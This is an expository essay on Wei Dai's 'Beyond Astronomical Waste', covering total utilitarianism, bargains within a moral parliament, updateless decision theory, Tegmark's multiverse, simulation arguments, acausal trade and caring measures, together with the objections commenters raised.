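# Wei Dai's "Beyond Astronomical Waste": influencing universes larger than our own

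## Why our universe might be too small for a total utilitarian

Wei Dai uses "beyond astronomical waste" for the idea that most of the value humanity's descendants could bring about may lie outside our universe, in universes that can support far more computation and so far more lives. Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics, set out the idea in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a short essay published on 7 June 2018. He suggested that a superintelligence descended from us might find ways to affect such universes, for instance if ours is a simulation run in one of them. He included the idea under "Philosophical problems" in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list from 9 November 2025 of problems he had tried to make understandable to others, and described it there as the "possibility of influencing vastly larger universes beyond our own".

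The idea matters most to total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reasoned that if creating a person with a good life is comparable to saving a life, then bigger worlds full of happy people are better. On this view, the size of the universe limits how much good can ever come about, and Dai worried that the limit may be disappointingly low.

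### Astronomical waste

The phrase in Dai's title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It is his term for the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused and energy that could have sustained good lives dissipates. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 human minds at once (10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17). Every century of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with 10^10 biological humans around each star and still got more than 10^13 lives lost per second.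 His argument requires only that these numbers are huge, not that they are exact.

Bostrom argued that this should lead a total utilitarian to put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He equated cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth about one percent of the total, with avoiding a delay of more than 10 million years (one percent of a billion years is 10 million). Bostrom argued that much the same holds on any view that adds up welfare across people and does not discount the future much. In a footnote, he set aside the possibility that our actions have consequences for infinitely many people, and Dai's argument starts close to there.

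Dai counts computation instead of lives. In an October 2014 post, he gave the best guess at the time as something like 10^120 operations before our universe can no longer support life or deliberate computation of any kind. At Bostrom's rate for a brain, a century of one human mind takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, so 10^120 would be enough for more than 10^93 such lives. That is small only compared with the unlimited computation that physics had seemed to allow not long before.

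Dai uses the number 3^^^3 to stand for a vastly larger capacity. The notation is Donald Knuth's, and each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. With one arrow, 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation and equals 27. With two, 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A tower of only four levels already has more than three trillion digits, while 10^120 has 121, so dividing 3^^^3 by 10^120 makes no noticeable difference.

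### A bet on the size of the universe

Dai's 2014 argument begins with two hypothetical people, Tom and Eve. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3. Before finding out which is true, they agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

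Eve cares little about the far future, so a dollar is worth the same to her in either universe. Her expected gain is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100,000 = $450,000.

Tom loses $450,000 on average and wants the deal anyway. He does not spend money on himself. He spends it to raise the chance that the arrival of superhuman intelligence goes well, and the worth of that chance depends on how much the universe can hold afterwards. Let *s* be the good that a dollar does, by Tom's lights, in the small universe, and *b* the good it does in the big one. His expected gain is ½ × 100,000 × *b* − ½ × 1,000,000 × *s*, which is positive whenever *b* is more than ten times *s*. Given capacities of 10^120 and 3^^^3, a factor of ten is nothing. A dollar could be a trillion times less effective at improving the odds in the big universe and Tom would still come out ahead. He would even sell his million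 for a cent, if a cent was all that Eve would offer. (Dai made the figures up for convenience, and the actual price would depend on how well each of them bargained.)

The argument depends on Tom's valuation rising in proportion to capacity. A total utilitarian has to accept that, but someone who thinks the trillionth happy life adds less than the first does not, and would want better terms.

It also depends on neither side knowing the outcome. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on deals that people might make before very advanced AI arrives, contains a bargain with nearly the same structure. Bob is cautious about his future wealth and Annie is less so. Bob promises Annie part of his gains if stars or sunlight are one day auctioned, and Annie guarantees Bob some minimum if they never are. Both are better off by their own standards, but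 only if they sign before they know whether the auction will happen.

### The bet inside one person

Few people are wholly Tom or wholly Eve. Someone who takes both kinds of consideration seriously faces moral uncertainty. One proposal for handling it is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) described as a kind of metaphor that seems to get things roughly right. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and one does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the proposal further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They let delegates trade votes on one motion for votes on another, and they favoured a rule under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This rule protects minorities and gives every vote some value, which makes every vote worth trading.

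In *Moral trade*, Toby Ord (2015) defined moral trade as an exchange after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or their obligations are better met. In Ord's example, Paul gives up meat, although he does not think that animals matter, and in return Victoria sends several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Victoria cares much more about animals than about poverty, so she considers the money well spent. Dai noticed that delegates inside one person's head could trade in the same way, exchanging votes in one kind of universe for votes in another.

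Suppose, for example, that a person splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and theories that give little weight to astronomical waste, so each bloc has 50 of 100 delegates. They vote on two motions, one on what to do if the universe is small and one on what to do if it is large. Without a deal, each bloc has a 50 percent chance of winning either motion. Now the utilitarians trade all 50 of their votes on the small universe for 5 votes on the large one, Tom's ratio of ten to one. Their opponents are then certain to win the small-universe motion and still have a 45 percent chance on the other, where the utilitarians' chance rises to 55 percent. Both blocs prefer this to the even split.

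The person then learns that the universe is small, so half of the delegates in her parliament now have no say. This news doesn't make total utilitarianism less plausible to her, and her credence in it is still 50 percent. But it no longer influences her conduct, because its delegates traded that influence away on terms they were right to accept.

Dai thought he was in a similar position. If his parliament had been active when unlimited computation still looked possible, the delegates who care about astronomical waste would have traded away their votes in universes like ours, and those who care little about it would now be in control. Yet he still cared about it. Either his parliament had not been active at the time, he wrote, or his delegates had not been clever enough to make the deal. Should he act as though they had made it? And since cosmology remains unsettled, should his delegates start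 making such deals now?

### Whether a deal that nobody made can bind

Dai would pay because of updateless decision theory, which he proposed. It tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. A total utilitarian would have chosen to trade before learning the size of the universe, and so should stand aside after learning that it is small, whether or not any delegates ever met.

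Among several objections to this argument, one reader of the 2014 post said delegates shouldn't give influence away outright. Unlike money, a seat in a moral parliament can't be wasted, so its influence can still be redirected when new facts come in. A sensible parliament would therefore agree only to deals that specify who gets what depending on later discoveries. This is sound advice, but Tom and Eve's bargain already has that form, since the size of the universe determines who gives up influence. The advice does matter for how long the arrangement lasts. Cosmologists could change their minds again, and a well-drafted deal would then return power to the utilitarian delegates. Even now, it would arguably leave them in charge of any choice that matters only if the universe is larger than it looks.

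Another reader took the conclusion as evidence against the moral parliament as a model of how people think, or of how they should. Dai admitted that the result made him more sceptical of the model, but he did not believe that dropping it would help. The problem comes from trade between theories, and a method that forbids such trade has a serious defect. It will sometimes choose option B when every theory one takes seriously rates option A as better or no worse. In the example with 100 delegates, A is the traded arrangement and B is the even split.

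That is a strong argument for allowing such deals, but it applies only before the delegates learn the universe's size. Once they learn that it is small, the utilitarian delegates want their 50 votes back, and the unanimity that made B look foolish is gone. The argument therefore gives a good reason to trade in advance, but by itself it gives no reason to honour a trade that never took place.

Another commenter pointed out that the parliamentary model has a general problem with time. If the parliament meets afresh for each decision, it can't trade influence now for influence later, so it misses bargains that are better by every theory's standards. If it meets once to settle all future policies, it can make those bargains, but it must plan for all the ways the person's moral views might change as she learns more about ethics. The commenter leaned towards the single meeting but conceded that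 it was messy. Even a single meeting comes too late for someone who first hears of moral parliaments after learning the size of the universe, unless one adds the updateless principle.

Dai did not claim that the principle could support this conclusion. When a reader asked for arguments against using it, he said he knew of no specific one, but he found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought the theory might be wrong. The theory also needs an account of logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not yet worked out). Nobody had one, so nobody knew what the theory's mathematics was, let alone what it implied for creatures like us. Dai's delegates also never signed an agreement, and Forethought doubts that courts would enforce even a signed contract over income that does not exist yet.

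One commenter also doubted that people could keep the large-universe side of the bargain. Someone who learned that the stakes were 3^^^3 might be unable to work any harder for the long-term future, because huge personal sacrifices wear people out and leave them less productive for years. If the rest of the person cannot deliver that extra work, her utilitarian part never had anything to gain from the deal, and it owes nothing when the universe turns out to be small. This objection works against deals over effort and motivation, but less well against deals over money, which a person can move from one cause to another without exhausting herself.

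The same commenter doubted that an imaginary deal was necessary. A philanthropist who divides her giving equally between near-term and long-term causes, while unsure how big the future could be, will shift towards the near term if she learns that the future is smaller than she had hoped. She only has to update on the evidence. The commenter is right about the direction of the shift, but the deal has a much larger effect. The philanthropist, who has mixed views, might move some of her money, whereas the deal, if it binds, takes away nearly all of the total utilitarian's influence. Learning that the universe can hold only 10^93 lives gives a total utilitarian no reason to prefer near-term charity to reducing the risk of extinction, since that many lives still far outweigh anything near-term charity could achieve.

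### Large and small worlds

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on effective altruism, later generalised the argument beyond the two-person bet. Moral theories differ in how much more weight they give to agents who can have more impact. A conduct-based theory counts every agent equally, because anyone can lie or refrain from lying. An aggregative theory such as total utilitarianism weights agents by their impact. Others fall in between, for example by using the square root of impact. If the theories bargain before they know whose life they will guide, they will specialise. Larks supposes that impact follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have far more than the rest. The least influential 75 percent of people then account for 75 percent of what the conduct-based theory values, but only about 38 percent of expected impact. If the conduct-based theory takes the bottom three quarters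 and the aggregative theory takes the top quarter, both do better than they would with half a say over everyone.

The same bargain applies to worlds, which vary in size as people vary in influence. Suppose the moral theories bargain before any physics is known, including whether the accessible universe is infinite. An aggregative theory might give up all of its influence in finite worlds in exchange for control of the infinite ones. We then find that what we can affect is finite, so we should give the aggregative theories less weight. Larks asks whether this is unfair to those theories and is inclined to think not, because they are the ones that so strongly favor the trade.

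How much influence aggregative theories should give up in a small universe is less clear. It depends on their bargaining power, which is their initial weight relative to the prior probability of an infinite universe that one can influence. Infinite worlds may be impossible, or ethics may break down in them, and in either case influence there would be a bad thing to trade for. Consequentialist theories that discount what is far away in space or time lose little if the universe turns out to be finite, so they would keep most of their influence. Larks also notes that some other theory might give even more weight to size than total utilitarianism does, perhaps exponentially more, and so gain the influence in the largest worlds. Total utilitarians would then have given up the small universe without getting the large one in return.

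Cotra made a related argument in her 80,000 Hours interview, that people focused on the long-term future should be willing to trade all of their influence for a say in ever larger universes. When a listener later asked what this assumes, she agreed that one's prior over the size of the universe must have an infinite expectation. If the expectation is finite, universes of ordinary size hold a definite share of the expected value, and a utilitarian should trade that share away only for something of comparable value. If it is infinite, any finite universe holds a vanishingly small share and is worth giving up for almost anything. Dai's pair of 10^120 and 3^^^3 has a finite expectation, but the small universe's share is so close to zero that Tom behaves in the same way. Someone who never gave much credence to enormous universes would have far less reason to trade.

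One could also deny that our universe is small. One reader of the 2014 post thought it almost certainly infinite, and added that any non-zero probability of infinite computation makes the expected amount infinite. Others replied that an infinite universe is of little use if its expansion keeps accelerating. By one commenter's figure, a ship leaving now at the speed of light could never reach 92 percent of even the observable part. And if every possibility deserves some probability, then every action has some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm, so its expected value is undefined. The policy researcher David Manheim, who credits Dai's work as an early influence, has since argued that physics puts a finite limit on the value anyone can attain. The argument about Tom and Eve depends on the reachable amount, which is finite on present cosmology.

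*Beyond Astronomical Waste* opens with the choice that this leaves a total utilitarian. She can act as if the deal had been made and stop caring about the comparatively little that our universe has to offer. Or, if she finds the deal unconvincing, she can look for sources of value far greater than all the good lives that would fit in this universe. Dai looked for such sources. Finding one would matter even to someone who accepts the deal, because Tom's bargain depends on how much his money can affect, in this universe or any other. If decisions made here can shape a universe of 3^^^3 operations, Eve owes Tom $100,000.

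## How a larger universe could be influenced from ours

People in our universe can affect a larger one only if four things are true. Other universes must exist. Some must support far more computation than ours. Some of those must contain simulations of our universe, or at least beings who work out what we will do. Our decisions must make a difference in those universes. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai drew the first two premises from a hypothesis by the physicist Max Tegmark, thought the third likely if the hypothesis is true, and listed several ways in which the fourth could hold.

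### Many universes, some of them vast

Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis holds that physical reality is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract entities with relations between them. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he argued for it from the premise that a reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of such a reality can't rely on human concepts, he reasoned, and what remains without them is pure mathematics. If every other mathematical structure exists in the same way as ours, then there are universes with every consistent set of laws. Tegmark calls this collection the Level IV multiverse. (Levels I to III are regions too distant to see, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics.)

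He also appealed to simplicity in *Shut up and calculate* (2007), where he compared the information that picks out our universe to a telephone number. A theory too short to specify every star and grain of sand must describe all possible arrangements of them, and the extra bits only identify which arrangement is ours. By this standard, specifying Level IV takes no bits because it has no free parameters.

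*Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that all pure mathematical structures exist but rejects Tegmark's conclusion that our world is one of them. It argues that a world with a fully objective description instantiates a mathematical structure, much as seven pebbles instantiate the number seven, but that it doesn't follow that the world is that structure. If the world isn't, a structure that describes a universe of 3^^^3 operations might exist only as the number seven does, and nobody would live in it. Tegmark argues in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) that his opponents must then believe our universe has properties that its perfect mathematical description leaves out. They could accept that, since being physically real may be such a property.

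Dai's argument needs only one real universe with enough computing power and a simulation of ours, not the whole hypothesis. But Tegmark's version would include enormous universes, because nothing limits the size of a mathematical structure, whereas the multiverses of ordinary cosmology share our basic physics and may share its limits.

In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark also explored a narrower version of his hypothesis. He wondered whether the original was undermined by Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. In the narrower version, the Computable Universe Hypothesis, computable functions define the structure of physical reality. *Some remarks on the mathematical structure of the multiverse* (2016) explains that this version admits only decidable statements. It still allows universes of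 3^^^3 operations, since a computer could in principle calculate every step, but it rules out universes whose inhabitants can answer questions that no computer can, which one of Dai's routes depends on.

### Who would simulate us

If our physics is computable, Level IV already contains simulations of it. Tegmark described a computer simulation as a function applied repeatedly to its own output, n → f(n) → f(f(n)), which makes it a mathematical structure. Dai also allowed for "natural simulations", in which a very large universe happens to contain a simulation of ours that nobody intended. A program called a dovetailer would produce one by running every possible program in turns: a step of the first, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Given unlimited computation, it would eventually reach any moment in the history of any computable universe.

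The premise fails if no computer can reproduce our physics. A narrower doubt is that minds like ours may need a physical material that nobody can copy. If simulated people only lack experiences, we know that we aren't among them, but a simulation could still reproduce our decisions, and whoever ran it could act on them. If our choices also depend on something that nobody can copy, the simulation would diverge from what we do, and we would control nothing in it.

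Dai's claim differs from the better-known simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true. Almost all civilisations at our stage fail to reach a "posthuman" stage at which they could run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that reach it want to, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach that stage, f_I the fraction of these that are interested, and N_I the average number of simulations that an interested one runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

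f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1).

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred gets that far, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. The product is 100, so about 99 percent of such people live in simulations. Bostrom expected the number of simulations per interested civilisation, N_I, to be extremely large, because a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its power. He argued that someone with no evidence about whether she is simulated should set her credence that she is equal to the share of such people who are.

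Bostrom's simulators live in a universe like ours at a later date, and he assumed only computers that known physics allows. Dai's simulators may live under other physical laws that allow far more computing power, so his argument, unlike Bostrom's, depends on a multiverse. Dai can set aside Bostrom's first two possibilities, because even if nearly every civilisation in universes like ours dies out or loses interest in running simulations, some other universe may still contain a simulation of us.

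Simulators in a universe with more computing power could also keep the simulation running for longer. Bostrom's simulators save computation by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. They would have to model our computers down to individual logic elements, but he saw no difficulty in this because our present computing power is negligible beside theirs. It would no longer be negligible once a superintelligence had turned galaxies into computers. Simulators in a universe of our size could hardly keep the simulation running then, while simulators with 3^^^3 operations available would barely notice the extra computation.

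### Choosing for every copy

If a person and a thousand simulated copies of her face the same decision with the same evidence, they all reason identically and so make the same choice. *Anthropic Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theory differ on whether an agent can make use of this fact.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist considers only what her choice causes. Defecting earns her a dollar more whatever the copy does, so she defects, the copy does too, and each gets $1. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence of the copy's choice, so she cooperates and gets $2.

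Updateless decision theory, which Dai relied on for the 2014 deal, also recommends cooperating. An agent who follows it chooses for all her copies at once, because her decision settles what their shared reasoning will produce wherever anyone carries it out. Dai applied this to simulations in 2010. He argued that one should consider oneself to be all of the copies and decide for them together, rather than assign a probability to being the original. The decision should give more weight to the copies whose actions matter more by one's own values. He added that the number of copies can depend on the decision itself, since nobody may ever run the simulations if the original chooses badly.

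A later comment in that discussion called this kind of answer technically correct but incomplete. A device might give its user pleasure if she lives in a simulation and pain if she doesn't. Switching it on would have no far-reaching consequences, so she only has to weigh a thousand pleasures against one pain. Updateless decision theory leaves the weights to her preferences, but few people have preferences about how to weigh them.

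Exact copies are also the easy case. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* begins with a near-copy of you who differs only in the colour of their shoes and will almost certainly cooperate if you do. It uses "acausal influence" for whatever links your choice to theirs, and this influence weakens as the two of you become less alike. That is a problem if a simulation contains only people roughly similar to us, but not if it reproduces our universe faithfully.

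Critics object that such a choice only reveals what the copies do. Defenders reply that in a universe governed by laws, flipping a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. This reply is not enough, because a causal decision theorist can answer that the switch is causally connected to the lamp, while separate universes have no such connection. But she doesn't have to reject all of Dai's routes to influence. If she lives in a simulation, she is inside the base universe's computer and her actions have ordinary effects on that universe, so the odds of being in a simulation matter a great deal to her.

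Even someone who chooses for all her copies may have different priorities from Dai's. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* considers the possibility that most of our copies live in short-lived simulations run by superintelligent civilisations. Help with quick results would then happen once for every copy, but most of those simulations would end before the far future and before producing the superintelligence that Dai hopes will reach the base universe.

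### Ways out of a simulation

Dai named four ways in which our descendants might leave some of the simulations that contain them:

- They might exploit a flaw in the software or hardware of the computer that runs the simulation.
- They might exploit a flaw in the psychology of the simulators.
- The simulators might let them out from altruism or for other moral reasons.
- The simulators might have some other use for them, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with.

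For the last of these, Dai pointed to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, although the escape it describes leads only to another universe similar to ours. In all four cases, leaving would mean that a machine in the base universe keeps running our descendants and gives them access to the world outside.

Attentive simulators would make it hard to exploit a flaw in the computer. Bostrom supposed that they could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. In a natural simulation nobody is watching, but there is also nobody to persuade or befriend, so exploiting a flaw is the only way left. The ways can also conflict, since simulators who catch the people they simulate probing the machine have less reason to release them out of kindness. One reader, reviewing the essay some years later, thought that people today could at least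 try to be the kind of people who would be safe to scale up, in a way that simulators could detect.

### Influence without a running simulation

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that gives the correct answer for every program. Such oracles exist as mathematical structures, so Dai took Tegmark's hypothesis to imply that some universes contain them.

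Suppose someone in a larger universe with a halting oracle writes a program that would simulate our universe's history and stop if our descendants ever built a certain monument. Without running the program, she asks the oracle whether it would stop, and acts on the answer. Our descendants' decision about the monument determines the oracle's answer, and therefore what she does. If Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis is true, no such oracles exist, and we couldn't influence a larger universe this way.

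Superintelligent beings without an oracle might still work out our decisions by reasoning. Anyone can tell that the product of two even numbers is even without multiplying them, and a mind that understood us well enough might predict our choices in a similar way. This route remains possible in a computable multiverse, but it requires that human decisions have such shortcuts, and some calculations have no known shortcut. A causal decision theorist would reject both routes, because nothing passes from our universe to the other.

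### The search for larger universes

Dai would leave the task of influencing larger universes to a superintelligence descended from us. It would first determine whether the project was advisable. If so, it would use some fraction of our universe's resources to search, by computation or by reasoning, for much bigger universes that simulate ours or that we can control in some other way. Then it would work out which actions in our universe would have the best expected consequences in those larger ones.

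The superintelligence couldn't search by running the candidate universes, because a universe limited to 10^120 operations cannot run one of 3^^^3. It would have to reason about them in outline, asking for example which simple laws produce large universes and why anyone in those universes would simulate ours. And since all its exact copies act alike, it could not act differently in each universe. An action that persuaded one group of simulators to let it influence their universe might lead another to shut the simulation down, and the superintelligence would have to weigh these outcomes with no way to test its judgment.

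### Acausal trade

The inhabitants of another universe might also do what we want in return for something they want here. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction or simulation of what the other would do. If each side predicts that the other will cooperate only with those who cooperate, both have a reason to cooperate. If each side fully simulates the other, each simulation contains another and the process never ends. The agents can avoid this regress by using proofs about how the other side reasons.

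The post *Universes can specialize*, from April 2026, describes such trade between whole universes. Suppose we want widgets, and our universe can turn the same resources into either one widget or ten diamonds. The inhabitants of another universe want diamonds, but theirs can yield either ten widgets or one diamond. If each side makes what it wants, the total is one widget and one diamond, but if each makes what the other wants, the total is ten of each. The post compares producing what you prefer to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and predicts that mature civilisations will simulate many universes, learn what their inhabitants value and cooperate only with those who cooperate. Our universe would end up mostly full of whatever it is best at producing for others.

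Such trade could involve more than two parties. A civilisation could help diamond-lovers and receive help from others in return, or all the participants could pursue a single compromise between their values, which might make comparative advantage less important. Emery Cooper, whom the writer consulted, thought it plausible that universes with different physical laws would specialise considerably, but also expected an important role for compromise goods that satisfy several value systems at once.

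It is harder to see what a small universe could sell to a vast one. Buyers who want as many diamonds as possible, for example, can make far more in their own universe than we could supply. Dai suggests in a footnote that some agents want a particular small structure to exist in many universes, or want a whole small universe to be used in a particular way. Most universes that are neither huge nor especially productive might be able to provide these things, he suggests.

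One reader of the post asked how anybody could know from armchair speculation alone that other universes exist. The writer was busy and suggested asking a chatbot, but also said that people who had thought about acausal cooperation tended to believe in it. Another reader objected that such appeals discourage thought. The writer agreed that the post could be read as a conditional claim about what follows if acausal cooperation works. The post therefore adds no support to the premise that other universes exist, which still depends on arguments like Tegmark's.

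Another objection was that trade on Earth moves goods to the people who want them, and nobody can ship goods between universes. The writer conceded that the case depends on caring about what exists elsewhere. A total utilitarian cares because a good life counts equally wherever someone lives it. An egoist like Eve has no reason to care unless she might be living in one of the other side's simulations.

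The most basic objection was that nothing here can alter what other universes contain, so any resources spent on their inhabitants' wishes are wasted. The writer answered with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a box only if she foresaw that you would leave a smaller one alone. Your way of deciding determines both what you do and what a good predictor expects, so whether the box holds the prize depends on it. Whether this answer succeeds depends on the same dispute as the game against one's copy, since a causal decision theorist should take both prizes and refuse to trade.

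The critic then argued that societies willing to give up rewards at home would be very rare. Others have similarly argued that natural selection does not favour agents for getting what they want in another universe. The usual reply is that a civilisation in control of its own design no longer faces much selection. Finding a partner may be the more serious obstacle. Possible agents outnumber the atoms in our universe multiplied by the femtoseconds it will last, so one sceptic reckoned that devoting even one atom to any of them for one femtosecond would be too much. Defenders would restrict the search to simple physics and to preferences that many agents share. That helps, but nobody has shown that it narrows the search enough.

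### Simulators as an audience

In 2010, Dai thought that people might reasonably consider their unsimulated copy's actions the most far-reaching, and so act mostly as if that copy were the only one. In 2025, he wrote that influence through his simulated copies had become about as important to him as influence in base universes.

He gave four reasons. First, he had come to think that universes with vastly more computing power than ours probably exist, and that they would contain more simulations of him than he had supposed. Second, he had thought of more motives for running simulations. Besides studying their ancestors, simulators might want to trade acausally, learn about aliens, study the distribution of superintelligences, gather philosophical ideas, amuse themselves or do good. Third, he had been fortunate in ways that seemed likelier in a simulation. Fourth, civilisation was doing badly.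 Key decision-makers looked likelier than in 2010 to ignore important philosophical and strategic ideas during the transition to advanced AI, which made trying to influence base reality less worthwhile.

Dai's good fortune is the weakest of these reasons. It is evidence of a simulation only if fortunate people are simulated more often than they occur naturally, and he did not argue that they are. The state of civilisation does reduce what Dai could achieve if he is not in a simulation. He used it only to make that point, and it is not evidence that he is in one.

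Dai has elsewhere described how simulators might gather philosophical ideas. A civilisation unsure of its own judgement could simulate thousands or millions of others and count how many believed they had solved ethics or decision theory, and how many different solutions they had reached. One reader thought a civilisation was unlikely to be wise enough to distrust its philosophy and capable enough to run the simulations, yet still bad at philosophy. Dai replied that any sufficiently reflective civilisation might want the extra check, since it would use few resources compared with wasting a universe on a mistake.

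Dai now thinks and writes partly for possible simulators, hoping his ideas will interest or benefit some of them even if people here largely ignore them. This doesn't require us to escape a simulation or build a superintelligence. A reader asked what had convinced him that the richer universes exist, and added that it was hard even to decide which kinds to admit. Dai agreed that all of this was very difficult to reason about and said his view was just his best guess.

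## How much more a larger universe could be worth

A universe that could run 3^^^3 operations could hold incomparably more lives than ours, but influencing it might not be worth incomparably more than influencing ours. That depends on how fast value grows with size, and on what to do when the moral theories one takes seriously disagree about this. Dai argued about both in the comments under *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, mostly with one critic who thought his numbers were much too high.

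### Bounded and unbounded totals

A different reader, who raised the issue first, suggested that there may be some measure of "observer weight" over all mathematical structures, and that our universe may already have far more than 1/3^^^3 of it. That would limit how much a total utilitarian could gain elsewhere. Even without such a measure, the reader wasn't sure of caring in proportion to numbers that large.

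Dai replied by splitting his credence in total utilitarianism between an unbounded and a bounded version. On the unbounded version, value grows without limit as the number of good lives increases. Dai thought this version would very likely favour trying to control larger universes, if it could work at all. On the bounded version, total value has a ceiling, for instance because every universe has a moral weight and the weights add up to a finite sum. Here he saw no reason why larger universes couldn't be worth at least several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than ours, unless the ceiling is particularly low.

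The bounded version gives up part of what defines total utilitarianism, because near a ceiling, twice as many equally good lives are no longer twice as good. People still consider it because the unbounded version has problems, and Dai said it wasn't clear how that version could formally work.

Infinite worlds cause some of the trouble. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, considered a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Anybody can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite amount to an infinite one changes nothing. So if the value of a world is the sum of the value in it, causing a famine is no worse than ending world hunger. A total utilitarian who relies on Tegmark's hypothesis for larger universes has this problem, since some mathematical structures are infinite.

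Finite worlds also cause problems if there is no limit to how good they can be. A lottery could offer a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever finite prize you won, you would swap it for a coin flip that gives you a new ticket on heads and almost nothing on tails, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. Since you would swap any prize, you may as well swap before looking, which means treating a half chance of a ticket as being as good as a ticket.

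*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proves a general version of this. Preferences with unbounded utilities can't meet three modest requirements together: that a chance of something better is worth less than having it for certain, that preferences are transitive, and a very weak dominance principle (roughly, that mixing good gambles together can't produce a bad one). One objection was that this lottery causes trouble for many theories, so its odd results are weak evidence against any one of them. The author answered that the trouble also came up in ordinary questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, and that letting utility grow in line with population gave no coherent answers to them.

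One reader of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* was content with unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and extremely bad events are sufficiently unlikely. That condition can be met for many lotteries but is hard to meet for universes. A common way of assigning probabilities to theories of physics gives higher probabilities to theories with shorter descriptions, and 3^^^3 takes only five characters to write. A universe of that size would therefore get a small probability, but one far larger than one in 3^^^3.

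### Caring measures

A caring measure assigns each universe, or each region of one, a weight for how much it counts morally, and the weights add up to a finite total. A commenter proposed basing the measure on algorithmic probability, which roughly halves a universe's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. Universes with a short description, as ours seems to have, would then get a fairly large share of the total.

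Size by itself hardly matters on such a measure. A program that generates a universe of 3^^^3 operations need not be longer than one that generates ours. If the two programs are equally long, both universes have the same weight. The larger one spreads that weight over more inhabitants, so its huge advantage from counting lives disappears.

Dai granted most of this but argued that, under a caring measure, what matters is how densely a universe can hold valuable things. Ours does badly by that standard. If it supports only 10^120 operations, more than 99 percent of it will be devoid of value under many ethically plausible ways of spreading the measure over regions of space and time. Suppose our universe and another have equal weight, each spread evenly over its space and time. If valuable activity fills 1 percent of ours and all of the other, the other is worth 100 times as much.

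The critic accepted this but noted that a measure could go by position among the computations that a universe performs, rather than by literal location. Empty space would then not reduce the inhabitants' weight. Anyone unsure which measure is right will include some measures of this kind, and they dominate the result for sparse universes such as ours. If half the measure in the illustration goes by location and half by computation, our universe scores 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505 and the richer one scores 1, so the advantage falls from 100 to about 2. The critic argued that the ratio gets closer to 1 as the mixture gets broader.

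Caring measures also have drawbacks. Bostrom lists value density and discounting among the possible fixes for the problems that infinite worlds pose, but he considers such fixes only partly effective, with severe side effects. For a utilitarian, perhaps the oddest consequence is that a happy life counts for less merely because it takes place in a larger universe.

### The dispute over a factor of 100

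To show that size should still matter a great deal to many utilitarians, Dai proposed a thought experiment in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations, and nobody can influence any other universe. He suggested that a large coalition in one's moral parliament would be at least 100 times happier to learn that our universe is the larger one, and would be willing to bet accordingly. Dai thought this was true of more than 80 percent of the part of him that cares about astronomical waste. The critic might have said 50 or 60 percent.

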